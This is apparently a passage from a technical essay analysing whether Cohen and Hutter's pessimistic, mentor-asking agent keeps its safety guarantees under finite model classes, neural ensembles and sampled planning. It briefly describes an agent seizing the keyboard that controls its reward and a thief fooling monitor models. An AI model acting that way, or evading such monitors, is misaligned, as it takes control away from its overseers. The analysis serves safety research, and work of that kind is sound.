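Kaji and colleagues prove that small changes in belief generally don't vary $x$ enough to expose the error. A small revision of belief changes $x$ slightly, which produces even less information, and the learner settles on a wrong slope. The proof covers smooth decision rules that, like this one, react to changes in the believed slope that the current data can't detect.

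A mentor who chose $x=2$ would break the deadlock, because the outcome would average 5 while the learner's belief predicts 4. A learner using Cohen and Hutter's rule would also keep some reason to ask. It can become certain of a slope only after seeing enough variation to identify the correct one, so its random draws from the posterior sometimes include a slope near 2. But Cohen and Hutter's proof does not cover this case, since it requires that the probability of drawing the exact truth never falls to zero.

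### When the true world is missing

If a finite model class does not contain the true distribution and the observations are independent, the posterior normally concentrates on the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the conditions, including that this model is unique.

An agent that finds the nearest model can still do worse than its mentor. Suppose a safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the mentor's arm gives 0.7 on average, but every world-model in the class assigns the mentor's arm a mean reward of either 0.2 or 0.4. Demonstrations move the posterior towards 0.4, which is still below 0.5, so the agent takes the safe arm forever and gets 0.5, while the mentor would average 0.7.

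The requests still fade. Once a single model has nearly all the weight, the agent's own best plan does at least as well under that model as the mentor's policy, so $X$ cannot exceed $Y$. An agent that has stopped asking may have learned what it needed or settled on a wrong model, and its request rate is the same in both cases.

Two wrong models can also be equally close to the truth, and the posterior can still strongly favour one of them. The guardrail's two biased coins were an example, and Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) calculate the size of the effect in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In their example the coin is fair, but one model gives heads a probability of 20% and the other 80%. After $n$ tosses, there is at least a 32% chance that one model leads by more than $\sqrt n/2$ bits. At 10,000 tosses this is 50 bits, or odds of about $10^{15}$ to 1.

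With these two models, both of Cohen and Hutter's long-run results can fail. Suppose the mentor always takes an arm that gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while the agent's models put its mean at 0.2 or 0.8. A safe arm gives 0.4. Let $\beta=0.9$ and let the noise $Z$ be uniform between 0 and 2. With equal weights, the agent takes the safe arm and asks the mentor on 10% of steps. After ten more failures than successes on the mentor's arm, the 0.8 model has a weight of about one in a million, and the agent asks about once in five million steps. During that time it gets 0.4 per step, while the mentor would average 0.5. Each request is still equally likely to succeed or fail, so the weights eventually return to equality by chance. The request rate then returns to 10%, so it never converges to zero.

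Even a unique nearest model can take many tosses to lead. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% model is nearer, but the 20% model still leads after 50 tosses with probability about 0.1. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, this probability would be about 0.00002.

Larger classes can behave worse. Grünwald and van Ommen fitted curves to data in which about half the points lay exactly on the true line and the rest were noisy, while every model assumed equal noise everywhere. Although the class contained a simple model that was the best by several measures, as the data grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated models that predicted badly. In a version with one large model, the posterior recovered, but only after far more data than a correct model would need. They caution that further study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar trouble.

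They repair this by raising each model's likelihood to a power below 1, which they learn from the data. In one example the power was about 0.4, so evidence of 20,000 to 1 counts as only about 53 to 1. A pessimistic agent that used this rule would drop models from its plausible set more slowly. The rule would not weaken the proof that a true model on the list seldom loses much weight, because it also reduces the effect of evidence against the true model.

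An agent's actions create a further difficulty because they determine what data it sees. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that beliefs concentrate on the models nearest the truth when each action is weighted by how often the agent has taken it, so the nearest model can change with the agent's behaviour. Suppose two arms each have a mean reward of 0.5. Model A predicts means of 0.9 and 0.5, and model B predicts 0.5 and 0.9. An agent that believes A pulls the first arm, and the results favour B. It then pulls the second arm, and the results favour A, so it keeps switching forever. The paper also shows that the frequencies of the actions can converge even when the actions do not, and gives other examples in which the frequencies don't converge either.

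Pessimism helps here only because the two models err in opposite directions. With both models in its plausible set, the agent correctly values each arm at 0.5. In the earlier example, both models undervalued the mentor's arm, so taking the lower of the two values made the estimate worse.

### A false world for every event

The safety theorem requires the model class to contain $\mu_E$, a copy of the true world that stops giving reward once the event $E$ happens. Cohen and Hutter note that the theorem extends to any class closed under this change, meaning that the class contains $\nu_E$ for every model $\nu$ in it and every event $E$ in some chosen set.

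Cohen and Hutter's own classes have this property because a program for $\nu_E$ can run $\nu$ and check at each step whether $E$ has happened. The checks add up over time, so they require each check to be faster than the class's overall time limit by a factor of $t$. A finite list of models can have the property for a finite set of events, but a list that designers wrote for another purpose usually has it for very few events.

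In a typical gridworld, each model is a map that labels every tile as empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Suppose a trap gives the lowest possible reward, 0, and let $E$ be the first step onto a particular unvisited tile. The class contains a twin for this event, which is the true map with a trap on that tile. An exact pessimistic agent with a high enough $\beta$ would therefore leave the first step to its mentor.

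Now let $E$ be walking round a dispenser three times without stopping. The agent knows all the tiles involved, and their contents never change in any model, so no model stops giving reward after the third lap. Raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.999999 may add more maps to the plausible set, but in every map the third lap is as harmless as the first. In an open area there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, sequences of ten moves, and no model in the class makes any of them dangerous once the tiles are familiar. The bound therefore no longer holds for any of these events, whatever the value of $\beta$.

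A finite class that contains the truth still gives a weaker protection. By the same argument as in the safety proof, but without $c_E$, the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu)}$$

As long as the true model stays in the set the agent considers, the pessimistic value of a plan is never higher than its true value. With ten initially equally likely models, setting $\beta=0.995$ keeps the true model in the set at all times with probability at least 95%.

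However, the true rewards may not punish every harm. If the agent's reward depends on which keys somebody presses, seizing the keyboard is optimal under the true model. An agent with the right twin on its list would still hold back, because nobody has seized the keyboard before, but an agent with a finite list that lacks the twin has no reason to.

Cohen and Hutter use the same closure property to prove a corollary: as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent probably never takes an action that its mentor would never take. A finite model class can meet the closure requirement for this corollary without anyone specifying a harm. For each pair of a world-model and a mentor-model, the designer adds a copy of the world-model that gives zero reward after the first action the mentor-model rules out. Ten world-models and ten mentor-models require 100 extra models. Kosoy's agent applies a similar test before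 it acts alone. Neither rule restricts an agent whose mentor has some small chance of taking every possible action.

### Adding the missing models by hand

For other events, the designers can add the twins to the list themselves. If a dispenser has 100 possible positions and the designers name 20 events to guard against, they need 2,000 twins, one for each pair of position and event. If each twin gets a tenth of its original's weight, the true model starts with weight 1/300, and a failure bound of 5% requires $\beta$ to be at least about 0.99998. This bound covers all 20 events together, because the proof can fail only if the true model loses weight, which would be the same failure for every event.

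But the designers had to know what the 20 events were. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers who could define every bad outcome could program the agent to avoid them all. Adding twins by hand is close to doing that, though it is a little more flexible than a ban because the agent may copy the mentor once the mentor has caused $E$ and the rewards have continued.

A program could also generate twins without knowing which events are dangerous. There are 1,364 sequences of one to five moves, so adding a twin for each sequence in each of the 100 worlds makes 136,400 extra models, which a computer can handle. These twins also cover any event made up of several such sequences, because the first time the agent causes that event, it must be performing one of the sequences for the first time.

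The agent would then treat every unfamiliar sequence as deadly. A mentor who moved at random would need about 7,700 steps to demonstrate every five-move sequence and about 15 million to demonstrate every ten-move sequence. Until then, the agent would have to keep to what the mentor had shown it.

*Safety cases for Pessimism* acknowledges that a pessimistic agent can't act if every action could plausibly end badly. The essay suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as "Am I telling a lie right now?", and averaging over everything else. The agent could then ignore far-fetched possibilities, such as God hating people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would make the agent more useful, but somebody has to choose the questions, which brings back part of the problem of naming the dangers.

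### Ten networks and ten levels of caution

A neural ensemble has no such list, and its members usually have equal weight. The plausible set's total weight must exceed $\beta$, so ten members at 0.1 each allow few distinct settings. $\beta=0.85$ requires nine members, and any $\beta$ from 0.9 up requires all ten. Settings of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.9999999 therefore give the same agent. Below 0.9, an arbitrary tie-break decides which members to leave out.

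Once all ten are in the set, avoiding a new danger depends on whether any of them predicts harm. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, at least one of ten members would predict harm 9.6% of the time, and at least one of 2,000 almost always would. If the chance were one in 10,000, even a set of 2,000 would include a member that predicts harm only 18% of the time. Real networks can all make the same mistake, so these figures are probably too high.

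*Safety cases for Pessimism* illustrates the requirement with a diamond under a video camera. Several models report whether the diamond is still there, and an alarm sounds if any reports that it is gone. A clever thief could fool every model that predicts what a person watching the video would say. The alarm works only if at least one model reports what the AI system itself knows about the diamond.

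Retraining a network can also remove the protection. In a Bayesian posterior, the ratio of the weight on $\mu_E$ to the weight on $\mu$ stays fixed until $E$ happens. But when a network that predicted harm trains on more data, its prediction about $E$ may change even though none of the new data involve $E$.

### Planning errors with a correct model

A planner can mishandle a danger that its world-model represents perfectly. Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.55 per step, but each use has a 0.1% chance of ending all rewards permanently. Action B always gives 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.999, always taking A yields a discounted average of about 0.275 per step, while always taking B yields 0.5. An exact search over six steps computes an average of about 0.549 per step for A, so the agent chooses A. Mentee's planner also searched six steps ahead, and at its discount factor of 0.99, those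 steps account for only 5.9% of the total discount weight.

The twin $\mu_E$ is easier for a short search to handle because its rewards stop as soon as $E$ happens. An agent with a short search could therefore avoid an unprecedented event and still enter an ordinary trap that becomes inescapable only after ten steps.

Planners that rely on sampling can misjudge or miss rare outcomes at any horizon. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that if an event has probability $p$ and the planner runs $m$ simulations, a simple estimate of $p$ has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{mp}$. For a one-in-a-thousand event, 1,200 simulations give an error of about 91%, and reducing it to 10% takes 100,000 simulations. Some planners draw a fixed set of random scenarios before they search. The search tree in *DESPOT* (2016), for example, contains only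 the histories that arise under its sampled scenarios, so a disaster that occurs in none of them cannot affect the plan.

A pessimistic planner also has to go through the plausible set model by model, because sampling from an average over models can miss those with low weight. The context-tree agent draws each simulated future from such an average over all its models. If $\mu_E$ has a weight of 0.0001, there is a 95% chance that none of 500 simulations uses it.

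Early simulations can also steer Monte Carlo tree search away from the best path. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) describes an example due to Coquelin and Munos, a binary tree in which the worse action looks much more rewarding near the start. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* shows that for a tree of depth $D$, the regret of UCT can be as large as $D-1$ nested exponentials. Ignoring constants, this is about 500 million at depth 3 and a number with more than $10^{23}$ digits at depth 4.

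Taking a minimum at every step turns planning into a two-player game against an adversary, and UCT has known weaknesses in such games. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) gave UCT a good chess evaluator and 50,000 simulations per move, and it played only about as well as an exhaustive search two moves deep, counting both players' moves. In artificial games, the time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of the critical moves. Because UCT averages its simulations, early mistakes keep distorting its estimates, and it can't settle on one line because the opponent keeps switching between replies.

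More searching can even make the choice worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) prove this for a family of artificial games in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, but only when the search explores extremely widely. With 1,000 simulations, the theorem requires an exploration constant of at least about 8,500, while the chess experiments used 0.4. Nguyen and Ramanujan also found experimentally that more searching made UCT's choices worse in a range of these games.

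### Noise in a minimum

Random errors tend to cancel in an average but lower a minimum. Suppose a plan is worth 0.5 under each of ten models, and the agent estimates its value under each model from 100 simulations that return 0 or 1. The average of the ten estimates has an expected value of 0.5, while the lowest estimate is typically about 0.42. With 10,000 simulations per model, the lowest rises to about 0.49. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality and notes that it shrinks as the estimates improve.

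The bias also affects requests for help. If $Y$ is 0.08 too low and $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent will keep asking on about 4% of steps even after it has matched its mentor. The planning error therefore limits how far the request rate can fall in a sampled version of the agent.

Choosing the best of several plans has the opposite effect, because the winner is often the one with the luckiest estimate. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, calculate the combined bias for an agent that takes the lowest of $N$ estimates for each action and then picks the action with the highest result. Suppose there are four equally good actions, and each estimate has an error spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Without discounting, the bias is:

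| Estimates per action | Average bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | $+0.60\,\tau$ |
| 2 | $+0.19\,\tau$ |
| 3 | $-0.07\,\tau$ |
| 10 | $-0.63\,\tau$ |

An agent that takes the lower of two estimates is thus still too optimistic on average. Lan and colleagues treat $N$ as a setting to tune and find that either kind of bias can help or hurt, depending on the environment. But it is a problem for a safety guarantee that the direction of the bias depends on the number of actions and estimates, regardless of whether any action is dangerous.

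Ordinary sampling noise makes a pessimistic agent too cautious, but simulations that miss a rare disaster make it too bold. The agent in Aryal and colleagues' trap bandit calculates expected values exactly. Suppose it instead estimated them from 50 simulated pulls per arm, with a 1% chance of the −1,000 outcome on each pull. In 61% of cases, no simulation would include that outcome, and the trapped arm would look worth about 0.7 even under the risky model. Taking the minimum over the safe and risky models would then provide no protection.

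### The cases side by side

Most of the experiments replaced both the universal mixture and the planner, and several dropped the mentor as well.

| Case | What replaced the universal mixture and exact planning | Mentor-level value and fading requests | Caution about unprecedented events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published pessimistic algorithm | Finite sums, full search to a horizon, minimum at every step | Unproved with this minimum | Proof seems to hold if the class contains the twin |
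| Context trees | Average over suffix trees, sampled search | No mentor | None |
| Mentee in a gridworld | Separate beliefs about each tile, six-step sampled search | Few requests and more reward than the mentor in tests, but the theorems' conditions fail | Only while the mentor explores |
| DistQL | A quantile of value for each state and action | Seen in one gridworld, no proof | Untried actions start with low values |
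| 2,000 reward networks | Equal networks, repeated policy updates | Fixed reward for help, no mentor | Only where enough networks predict harm |
| Pessimistic imitator | Exact posterior over 531,441 policies, no planning | Imitates only; the bound on requests holds but is far too loose | Acting alone, no likelier than the demonstrator to take any action, while it keeps the true policy |
| Guardrail | 1,024 hypotheses, exact check of each action | No mentor | Bound on one defined harm, at very strict settings |
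| Infra-Bayesian bandit | A few hypotheses, exact values | No mentor | Only the catastrophe that the designers included |
| Kosoy's agent | Finite list of worlds and advisors, exact planning | Finite-time bounds on regret and delegations | Relies on an advisor who avoids traps |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Class of mentor policies and a measure of distance, no planning | Finite-time bounds | Relies on similarity to situations the mentor has handled |

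Where a proof still applies in full, the model class is assumed to contain the true world or the true mentor, and the agent calculates exactly. The agents that use neural networks or sampled search are supported by test results rather than by a proof that fully applies to them.

### Whether approximations keep the results

Cohen and Hutter write that tractable approximations may preserve their results in practice, or perhaps even in theory, and that good heuristics for Bayesian reasoning, when they arrive, will improve their agent too. They also expect a fairly pessimistic agent to remain useful, because an agent that is 99% pessimistic should act on roughly any pattern it is 99% sure of, and they suspect that people very often miss such patterns. With a finite model class, this applies only to patterns that some model in the class can express.

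The small experiments give this view some support. DistQL never stepped off the cliffs in its environment, the cautious networks drove more slowly when obstacles appeared on the road, and the strict guardrail allowed few explosions. When the cautious agents failed, it was mostly by earning too little reward. *Safety cases for Pessimism* calls this graceful rather than catastrophic failure.

The essay also argues that an adversary could extend the protection to actions nobody has tried. The agent trains inside the adversary's world-model, so it can try a new kind of lie there and be punished before telling it to a person. This works even if the most likely world-model punishes only the lies that people notice, as long as the adversary can choose a model that punishes all of them. The essay reports no experiment. Its argument also needs a form of the closure property, because the adversary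 must be able to represent the harsher model and its training must find that model.

A sceptic can reply that the researchers had thought of every hazard in these experiments. They drew the cliffs, placed the traps and set the explosion threshold, and in most cases the agent's model class already included the danger. Such tests can show that pessimism works when the model class contains the right model, but they don't measure how often it contains one for a danger nobody foresaw.

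More runs of the same test would not settle this. If an agent avoids a trap in all 20 runs, its failure rate for that trap could still be as high as 14%. A million runs would lower that figure but provide no evidence about other hazards. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) estimate very small failure probabilities more efficiently by simulating failures more often than they would naturally occur and correcting for this afterwards. But the tester must first define what counts as a failure, which is impossible for an event nobody has imagined.

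Testers could come closer by having one group fix the model class, the threshold and the planner, and then having a second group add hazards without seeing those choices. The share of hazards that the agent avoided would estimate its protection against dangers its designers had not considered, though only those the second group could think of. With a finite model class, testers could predict part of the result without running the agent, because if no model in the class predicts lower rewards after a hazard, the agent will ignore that hazard at every setting of $\beta$.
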